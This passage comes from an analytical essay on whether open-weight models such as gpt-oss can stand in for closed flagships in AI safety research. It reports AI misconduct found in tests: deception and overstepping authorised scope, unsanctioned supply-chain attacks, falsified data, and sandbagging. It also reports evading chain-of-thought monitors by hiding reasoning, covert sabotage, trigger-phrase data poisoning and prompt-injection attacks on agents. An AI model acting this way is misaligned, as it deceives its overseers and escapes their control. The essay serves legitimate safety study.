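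More runs help, but they can still leave the estimate for the flagship very uncertain. Suppose the group runs a thousand tests at c = −1 and another thousand on a model exactly at the threshold. It sees the behaviour 4 times in the first set and 18 times in the second, about as often as the curve predicts. The group can be fairly confident that the rate rises with capability, but its 95% interval for the flagship runs from about 3% to about 80%, even if it knows that the log-odds follow a straight line. If the behaviour needs a skill that models acquire only at c = 1, the group won't see it however many tests it runs below the threshold.

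### Whether open and closed models share a curve

The examples so far have assumed that open and closed models of equal capability behave alike. If nothing else that affects the outcome differed between them, a relation found in open models would also hold in closed ones, a property called transportability. But the models do differ in several ways, including their training data, their size, and the instructions and tools that developers give them.

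Researchers can test this assumption below the threshold, because some closed models also fall below it. For example, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini have similar general capability and resist known jailbreaks about equally well, but gpt-oss-120b makes more factual errors and protects its system message less reliably. So for some outcomes, a curve fitted to open models would mispredict closed models even below T.

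### Withholding models that misbehaved

When a developer withholds models because of the outcome being studied, the published results are biased at every capability level, including those below the threshold T. In this invented example, a developer has five models at each of two capability levels, both below T, and publishes only those that misbehave in at most 3% of runs.

| | Less capable models | More capable models |
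|---|---|---|
| Rates of all five models | 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% | 3%, 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% |
| Rates of the published models | 1%, 2%, 3% | 3% |
| True average | 3% | 5% |
| Average among published models | 2% | 3% |

Misbehaviour rises by two points between the levels, but outsiders see it rise by only one, starting from a figure that is too low. Testing the published models more thoroughly won't correct this, because the error comes from the missing models and not from inaccurate measurements.

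In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a closed model due in October, after internal tests raised safety concerns (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

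*OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had postponed the release, and that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools or services without clear permission, even where this could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* also describes the model as better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating in cybersecurity, so a high capability rating alone would not have kept its successor from customers, and the reported problem was how the new model tended to behave.

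The decision was probably good for users, but anyone who studies only released models will see a misleading series. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and particularly better at staying within its authorised scope. The next Astra model that customers received was GPT-6.2, in November. A plot of scope violations against release date will have no point for the unreleased model that got worse. That model would have been especially informative because whatever helped it finish more tasks may also have made it overstep its limits. Jain told the Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

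In this case outsiders at least know that a model is missing and roughly why, which they would not if a developer quietly dropped an open model for misbehaving. There is little sign that OpenAI strictly selected gpt-oss for good behavior, since it published the model despite its weaknesses with facts and system messages.

A capability test can also select on the outcome by accident. Suppose two models are equally capable and both are truly above T, but one sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. If the testers don't notice, that model is released and the other is withheld. Sandbagging models would then be overrepresented among published models, and outsiders who studied those models would overestimate how common sandbagging is.

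### Changing a model until it passes

Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to find the cause of the regression while continuing to refine the model. If GPT-6.2 Astra resulted from that work, OpenAI changed a model until it passed. Developers can do the same with dangerous capabilities, and the most durable way is to change what a model learns in the first place.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The last 50 billion tokens made up an "annealing" phase, with extra instructional and specialised material. One model saw all the text. For the others, O'Brien and colleagues first removed documents related to biological threats, using a filter with up to two stages:

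- A keyword search flagged any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 relevant documents. About 8% of the pre-training documents were flagged.
- A small classifier then read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. In the strongest version of the filter, O'Brien and colleagues skipped this stage and removed everything flagged.

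Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They removed some questions because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the full test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also scored the models on each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

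O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, whereas earlier safeguards, added after training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text undid one such safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out of the models.

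The resistance is modest in absolute terms. An attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly a hundred dollars to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be the attacker's main difficulty, since the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering also did little to stop models from using dangerous information supplied to them, and filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that combined them with fine-tuning.

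General ability and dangerous knowledge normally rise together, but filtering separates them. If a developer can reduce a model's knowledge of biological weapons without making it worse at anything else, the developer can publish a more generally capable model without crossing the biology threshold. That model would be a closer proxy for the flagship in research on, for example, how a model reports on its own work. But it would be a bad proxy for how the flagship handles requests that depend on the missing knowledge. It might give a harmless answer only because it doesn't know a harmful one.

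Filtering is hard to reverse, which is a drawback here. A researcher can easily undo a refusal or a weak safeguard to recover something like the original model, but filtering that stops an attacker from restoring the missing knowledge also stops the researcher. O'Brien and colleagues partly solve this for their own models by publishing filtered and unfiltered versions, so others can measure what the filtering changed. A developer that filters an open sibling to get it under a threshold could hardly publish the unfiltered version too.

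O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. In earlier studies, filtering out toxic text had sometimes made models less robust. If they are right, a filtered model's propensities may be fairly representative even where its knowledge isn't. But they warn that removing so much text could affect behaviour in ways that standard tests miss. Their models were small, trained only until they passed 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, and never trained to follow instructions, so the results don't show how far filtering can remove knowledge from a flagship model without affecting its abilities.

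OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini suggests only that halving some of the biology datasets changed little. It can't show the effect of filtering out hazardous text, because the filters came from GPT-4o and OpenAI may have used them on o4-mini too.

### Later work on filtering

Later papers mostly accept that filtering training data resists fine-tuning better than removing knowledge after training, but several describe its limitations. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that filtering needs accurate labels for enormous amounts of text, which are hard to get. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens rather than whole documents, because unwanted material often appears in otherwise harmless documents and removing them loses good text.

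Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed a subject during pre-training. They alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring the model up to an unfiltered model's level as they did when the data had only been filtered. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting non-medical text. Using this method on a closed model's open sibling would make the release safer but probably less representative of the closed model.

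The sharpest criticism of *Deep Ignorance* concerns the explanation for its results. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rewrites some of the weights in the published models without changing their outputs. This is possible because the attention mechanism multiplies two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Doubling one set and halving the other, for example, leaves the products the same, but a step of fine-tuning then changes the two sets by different proportions. After a rewriting of this general kind, which takes little compute, the unfiltered model had lost no information but recovered more slowly under attack than the strongly filtered one.

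Slow relearning may partly reflect how the weights are arranged, so it is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. This criticism doesn't affect the finding that the filtered models knew less before anyone attacked them, and that finding matters more for their use as proxies.

### When extrapolation is reasonable

An inference from models below the threshold to a flagship is easier to defend if researchers base it on several models, know why the outcome changes with capability, and predict a stronger model's result before anyone measures it.

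A known mechanism can justify a curve that the data alone would not. Suppose a model can sabotage a project only by completing five steps, and each succeeds independently with probability q. The attempt then succeeds with probability q⁵, which is about 3% when q is 0.5 and 59% when q is 0.9. A group that only counted successful sabotage by weak models might see almost nothing, and without knowing the mechanism it would have no reason to prefer this curve to a flat one. If it knew the mechanism and measured each step separately, it could predict the steep rise.

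Developers have long used weaker models to predict the performance of stronger ones. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a curve to models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict its final loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, and the prediction proved highly accurate. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) examined tests of tasks that take many steps. It set aside the top tenth of models on each test, including GPT-4, and accurately predicted their scores from much weaker models, though those scores already existed. Both results concern ability, so neither shows that misbehaviour is equally predictable.

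*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied whether a model's activations distinguish a test from real use, in 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. It found that this distinction grew with model size according to a power law, and claimed that the law would let people forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) looked at more sizes within each model family and found no such law. It measured how well a simple detector could separate the two kinds of text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Gemma 2 family, the score fell with size, from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586. In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion, the family's lowest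 score. Extending the trend from the smaller Qwen models would have predicted a score above 0.792. This is a workshop paper by one author, and it doesn't test models larger than those in the original study. But it is a good reason to distrust a curve drawn through one or two models from each of several families.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, ran a better test of extrapolation. A safety probe is a detector that reads a model's activations, and they wanted to know how accurate a probe on a larger model would be. They trained probes on 20 open models from five families, for six tasks such as recognising false statements and harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks. They measured each probe's error, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect detector. With plenty of training examples, the error followed

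$$E(N)=AN^{-\alpha}$$

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. For false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so each doubling in size reduced the error by about 14%.

Wu and Wei fitted their laws to the smaller models in a family and recorded a prediction for each larger model before measuring it. The predictions for the next larger model were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases, and within 0.05 in 97%. But a miss of 0.02 is large when the error is already small, and the best Qwen2.5 probe for false statements had an error of only 0.056. The constants also varied between families, so in a model eight times larger, the same law would leave 44% of the original error in the Qwen3.5 family and 80% in Ministral-3. A researcher therefore needs several models from the flagship's own family, and even these give evidence only about how well a detector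 works, not about how often the model misbehaves.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions of misbehaviour more directly, although for a different purpose. The team, at OpenAI, forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT in 20 categories, including disallowed content and deceiving users about tool use. They gave GPT-5.4 the openings of real conversations with an older model and counted its bad responses. They compared this forecast with a much simpler one, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

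The simple forecast from the old model's rates did surprisingly well. On their main statistical measure, Williams and colleagues could not show that simulation with the new model was better overall, partly because many rates had hardly changed. But the old rate was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories, and the simulation came closer in 8 of those 11. An older model's rates also can't reveal a behaviour that the older model doesn't have. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues found that their simulation would have revealed this before release, whereas GPT-5's rates would not.

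These were successive closed models from the same developer, a few months apart, so the simple forecast was an easier task than predicting GPT-6.2 Astra from gpt-oss. OpenAI also published gpt-oss in only two sizes, and a power law with two constants passes exactly through any two points, even if it is the wrong law. It would take at least a third model from the family to show that the curve was wrong.

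## Which safety findings depend on the capabilities that are screened out?

Premise 4 of the objection, that the most important safety findings concern models above the release threshold, is true of only some findings. Researchers studying how much a model helps someone build a weapon need a model that can help. Those studying whether a model recognises tests or deceives its users may need one with good general ability, but not necessarily skill in biology or hacking. Some effects of training appear in models far weaker than gpt-oss.

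### Help for attackers

Uplift is the extra help that a model gives an attacker. The most direct way to measure it is a controlled trial in which some people attempt a safe version of a dangerous task with the model and others attempt it without.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial with 153 novices doing virology-related laboratory work. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. About 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core series of tasks. Assuming the groups were nearly equal in size, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet-only group to 6 in favour of the group with models. The trial therefore found no benefit, but it could not rule out that the models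 doubled a novice's chances. Reliably detecting a rise from 6% to 12% would require about 350 people in each group.

A trial of gpt-oss could help researchers choose better tasks and sample sizes, but it could not measure how much Astra helps a novice. OpenAI defines High in biology as meaningful help to a novice, so if it was right to rate gpt-oss below High, a trial should find little help. That result would be reassuring about gpt-oss, but researchers could learn almost nothing from it about a model that OpenAI rates High. If the trial found substantial help, it would mainly show that OpenAI had misjudged gpt-oss.

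### Safeguards with something to protect

It is also hard to learn from a weak model whether safeguards would hold on a dangerous one. OpenAI tested gpt-oss by inserting known jailbreaks into forbidden requests and grading whether the answers broke its policies. This kind of test works on a model of any strength, because an answer can break the policy without helping a criminal.

OpenAI added a more demanding test for Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. The attackers are automated, and they read the model's replies and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI scores each reply by whether it could meaningfully help with the harmful request, and the model passes only if it withstands every attack in the attacker's budget. If each attack independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that the model withstands n of them is

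$$(1-p)^n$$

With p at 1%, a model has about a 90% chance of surviving 10 attacks but only a 37% chance of surviving 100.

A model below High could do well on this test because it doesn't know enough to give meaningful help, even if it complies with every request. Its p would be low even if someone removed all of its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The number of attempts probably also depends on the model's capabilities, since people will try harder to break into one that can find unknown flaws in critical software than into one that fails easy exercises.

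Premise 4 therefore holds almost by definition for studies of uplift, and it holds for studies of safeguards when they measure how much harm gets through. An open sibling can still show that a type of attack gets past a type of refusal training.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that recognises a test could behave better during the test than elsewhere. OpenAI's release thresholds don't directly limit this ability, so an open model from OpenAI could in principle have as much of it as the company's closed flagship.

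The two studies that disagreed about whether evaluation awareness follows a power law both compared models by parameter count, which is a poor proxy for capability because small models have improved so quickly. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* included gpt-oss-20b, and its result for that model depended heavily on formatting, with the default chat template giving much higher detector scores than two alternatives.

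Manek also gave each model 400 items, half from tests and half from real use, and asked it directly which kind each item was. A model that guessed would score about 50%.

| Model | Score of a detector reading activations (0.5 is guessing) | Correct answers when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
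| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.873 | 50.8% |

The small Llama model had the clearest internal difference between the two kinds of text, but it did no better than chance when asked to tell them apart, and it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the items. The largest Gemma model did much worse at this task than the smallest, though it is surely better at most others. So a detector can find a difference in a model's activations that the model doesn't use in its answers. The accuracy of those answers follows model size no more steadily than the detector scores do.

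The results are different for OpenAI's recent flagships, but so is the measure. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, counted how often models mentioned in their chain of thought that they were being tested. At the same reasoning effort, this happened in 41.1% of samples from Astra and 27.7% from GPT-5.5. At its maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. The rate may therefore depend partly on how long a model thinks, as well as on the model itself.

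Recognising tests this often makes a model's other results hard to interpret. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo thinks Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

gpt-oss can't tell us how often Astra behaves well because it recognises a test. But researchers who have a model's weights can change its activations to strengthen or weaken the awareness, which earlier work has already done in an open model, and see whether the behaviour changes as well. If a model misbehaved much more once its awareness had been suppressed, that would be direct evidence that tests can make models look too safe. The size of the effect might not carry over to a flagship, but the method could.

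### Deception and exceeding authority

The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that deception and overstepping don't simply rise with capability, and that researchers therefore can't treat an open sibling's rate as a minimum for the flagship.

OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol continue from there. A language model simulated the replies from software tools. A monitor then flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval or getting around security controls. Astra received 34 flags (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%), a difference too large to plausibly be chance. The monitor found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, but Astra still had about 57% fewer flags in the tasks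 where neither model showed such signs.

The more capable model misbehaved about half as often, probably because OpenAI had improved its training. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, misbehaved more. Propensities can halve or worsen from one flagship to the next, so measuring them on gpt-oss wouldn't predict them well in flagships even if OpenAI had no release threshold.

Some kinds of overstepping do require a screened capability. AISI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target relies on.)

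According to OpenAI's system card, Astra did this in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how far this influenced its actions. But AISI has also reported unsanctioned actions by agents outside simulations designed to provoke them, in an ordinary cyber evaluation that covered seven models and 122 runs.

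gpt-oss would probably complete few of these attacks, but that wouldn't show that it respects limits. The rate of completed attacks is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs, and one succeeds in 1% of its attempts and the other in 90%. They complete attacks in 0.3% and 27% of runs, although their willingness is identical. A study of gpt-oss should therefore count attempts, including clumsy ones. Even this could miss something, because a model may never attempt an attack that it doesn't know how to begin.

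### Monitoring the chain of thought

A monitor is a second model that checks an AI system's actions for misbehaviour. If it can also read the system's chain of thought, it may detect the intention behind an action that looks innocent on its own. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour in these ways.

OpenAI had found that a model penalised in training for "bad thoughts" in its chain of thought can learn to hide them and continue to misbehave. It therefore did not directly optimise the chain of thought in either gpt-oss model. OpenAI hoped that this would let developers build monitors and let outside researchers study monitorability, so gpt-oss was meant to be a proxy for this kind of research.

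Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests behind this claim, Astra performed a task and a monitor answered a question about what it had done. For example, OpenAI gave Astra a hint, and the monitor had to work out whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score combines two rates, and is essentially

$$\text{score}=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

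where TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor catches and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra for most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning was often short or even empty, and it left out evidence the monitors needed. The gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer, but in two environments a clear gap remained even between reasoning of the same length. In one of them, which involved health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

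Outside researchers could have discovered some of this with gpt-oss. Its users can choose among three levels of reasoning effort, which change the length of the chain of thought, so researchers could have tested whether longer reasoning is easier to monitor. They could also have compared monitors that see only the reasoning with monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions. And they could have applied the pressure that OpenAI left out and looked for the point at which the model began to hide things, an experiment that people outside OpenAI can't run on Astra.

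They could not have discovered how much better Astra would be at controlling its reasoning. OpenAI measures this by adding an instruction about the chain of thought to an ordinary problem, such as to alternate capital and small letters. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the models followed the instruction at these rates:

| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
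| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It filled its chain of thought with a description of a sunlit desk and then answered correctly. If a model can do this, a harmless chain of thought is weaker evidence of harmless intentions.

The rise was somewhat predictable. On the log-odds scale, a straight line through the first two models' scores gives about 68% for the next release, close to the actual 60.9%. But this extrapolation was made after the fact, relies on two closed models, and treats each release as an equal step. If gpt-oss had scored about as low as GPT-5.5, its score would not have helped predict how steep the rise would be.

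OpenAI's account of the cause is also a problem for anyone who relied on gpt-oss. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought either, and quite confident that changes in the model's architecture aren't the cause. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to complete tasks without writing out any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks Astra can complete without a chain of thought may have become about ten times longer.

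OpenAI avoided the training pressure known to damage monitorability, but monitorability still declined in Astra. A group that found gpt-oss easy to monitor might reasonably have attributed this to the lack of such pressure and expected a flagship model trained with equal care to be easy to monitor too, but that expectation would have been wrong for Astra.

The release threshold may not be the main cause of this blind spot. A model's ability to control its reasoning isn't a Tracked Category, so OpenAI could publish a model that was good at it as long as the model stayed below High. An open model trained with the methods behind Astra might show at least the start of the decline. But the same reinforcement learning probably improves hacking and research skills too, and we don't know whether a model could acquire much of this control before it reached High.

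Deliberate evasion depends more clearly on skill. OpenAI instructed Astra to complete a coding task while secretly sabotaging a reconstructed version of one of the company's services. Astra evaded monitors that had access only to its chain of thought much more often than Sol did. The evasion rate was close to zero against a specialised monitor that had access to everything and flagged cases readily. But OpenAI's production system also has to decide which cases are urgent enough to alert the security team immediately, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering an immediate alert. It also deliberately did badly on tests without alerting monitors built to detect this.

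The critic in the invented case at the start was therefore right about this kind of result. A monitor that catches gpt-oss at sabotage has passed an easy test. But a newer model isn't always harder to catch. In a task that involved leaking confidential figures, monitors that saw only actions did better against Astra than against Sol, because Astra usually hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image metadata.

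OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary text about something else. For now, the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks Astra can do without much written reasoning. Outside researchers can also use gpt-oss to work on monitors that read activations instead of written reasoning.

### Effects of training that appear in weak models

Some important findings need very little capability. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code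 for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. So the cause was probably what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, not the insecure code itself.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They trained the models on narrow sets of harmful advice, such as bad medical advice, and some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. A model with 0.5 billion parameters is far below the High threshold in every category, and anyone can use one to study how a narrow fault in training spreads or to test a method for preventing it.

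The rate still differs between models, so measuring it in a small model won't establish it for a flagship. These experiments also don't show how much damage a misaligned flagship could do, which depends on its dangerous capabilities. But developers can use the basic warning, that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour may have broad effects, before anyone repeats the experiment on Astra.

Data poisoning, in which an attacker publishes documents in the hope that a developer will train on them, is another example. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20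 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training text, poisoning the largest models would have taken more than 5,000 documents.

This suggests that a larger training set dilutes the poison less than people might have hoped, which changes how one should think about the risk to flagship models. Applying the result to them still means extrapolating from 13 billion parameters and a very simple behaviour. Later training might remove the trigger, and teaching a model to sabotage software on cue could be harder than teaching it to produce gibberish.

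gpt-oss isn't much use for this experiment, since OpenAI had already finished its pre-training and didn't publish the text. Researchers need models they can train from the beginning, and small ones will do. The release threshold is irrelevant to them. If emergent misalignment and poisoning count among the findings that matter most, which seems reasonable, premise 4 is too broad.

### gpt-oss as an agent

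Some differences between gpt-oss and closed models have little to do with dangerous capability. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents in 14 areas of work, using simulated versions of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. In a direct attack, the user tries to make the agent do something harmful. In an indirect attack, someone other than the user plants instructions, for example in an email or a tool description. An attack counts as successful only if a program confirms that the agent fully achieved the harmful goal.

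Both of these models ran in the same software, OpenAI's Agents SDK:

| Measure | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 36.2% | 80.5% |
| Successful direct attacks | 46.5% | 58.8% |
| Successful direct attacks, file-system tasks only | 70.0% | 83.6% |
| Successful indirect attacks | 28.5% | 46.7% |

According to Chen and colleagues, gpt-oss complied with most attacks but often failed to carry them out, which made it look like the safer agent.

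Results for separate areas of work suggest that indirect attacks can fail because a model lacks the capability to carry them out. On customer-relationship software, gpt-oss completed only 4.2% of ordinary tasks, and indirect attacks on it succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 66.4% for GPT-5.2. On telecommunications tasks, the two models were almost equally competent, with gpt-oss completing 65.0% and GPT-5.2 completing 71.8%. Indirect attacks in that area succeeded more often against gpt-oss (53.1%) than against GPT-5.2 (43.3%).

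Dividing the completion rate for direct attacks by the rate for ordinary tasks isn't enough to correct for competence. In legal work, gpt-oss completed 9.7% of ordinary tasks but 60.5% of direct attacks, so the harmful tasks must have been easier for it. The overall comparison can also be misleading, since GPT-5.2 completed 85.7% of ordinary legal tasks but only 59.5% of the direct attacks.

The choice of attacks may also have made GPT-5.2 look worse. Chen and colleagues refined each attack for up to ten rounds against a substitute agent, such as one running GPT-5.1, and kept the attacks that worked. An attack selected because it worked on GPT-5.1 is probably more likely to work on the closely related GPT-5.2 than on gpt-oss. When Chen and colleagues stated the harmful goals plainly, without these refinements, almost all the agents refused.

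The software around the model mattered more than the choice between gpt-oss and GPT-5.2. When Chen and colleagues moved GPT-5.2 from the Agents SDK to another framework, OpenClaw, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 58.8% to 38.6%, while ordinary performance dropped by only two points. That 20-point drop is larger than the 12-point gap between the two models. Chen and colleagues didn't run gpt-oss in OpenClaw, so we don't know whether it would have benefited as much.

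Safety training probably matters as well. In OpenClaw, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 86.3%, but direct attacks succeeded 59.6% of the time against the DeepSeek model and 28.9% against GPT-5.5. General competence and the surrounding software can't explain much of that difference. We can't infer from this comparison how much of gpt-oss's compliance comes from its own safety training, because OpenAI trained gpt-oss and a different company trained the DeepSeek model.

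The best explanation for why fewer attacks succeeded against gpt-oss is its limited competence at ordinary tasks, which OpenAI doesn't screen for. gpt-oss completed none of the travel-booking tasks, while GPT-5.2 completed 95.3%. Being able to book a flight doesn't bring a model closer to the High threshold, so OpenAI could publish a much better office agent and stay below it. Unless OpenAI also improved the model's safety training, more of the attacks would probably succeed.

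## Where else can models above the threshold be studied?

Some research needs a model above High, and OpenAI is unlikely to publish one. Researchers could use open models from developers that set a higher limit than OpenAI's, or no limit. They could also study the closed flagship under an agreement with its developer, as government institutes and a few specialist organisations already do.

### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

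AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models. AISI used two kinds of test:

- Narrow tasks, 70 in all, each test one skill such as reverse engineering or web exploitation. Models had five attempts at each. The easiest 18 tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 suit someone with over ten years of it.
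- Cyber ranges test whether a model can plan and carry out a whole attack. The main one, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs.

The closed models in the table are Anthropic's, apart from GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Open model | Comparable closed models on narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
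| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | As far as Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concluded that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

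AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. It made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability, so it may have slightly underestimated them. AISI warns against using the lag to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

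### Whether open models have reached High

AISI compared GLM-5.2 directly with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and found them about equal on the narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty. This suggests only fairly weakly that GLM-5.2 is High too. OpenAI may have rated GPT-5.3-Codex High only as a precaution. Carrying out whole operations is also one of the signs of High, and GLM-5.2 got only about a third of the way through The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 was probably close to the threshold, on one side or the other.

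Stronger open models soon followed. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to be released (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits, with credit for partial progress. Shen (2026) reports the average ExploitBench score for the leading American models in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

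| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on ExploitBench, while the leading closed models did so on about half the tasks. It completed The Last Ones once in ten runs, compared with six and seven times for the best closed models. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average step reached is the better guide.

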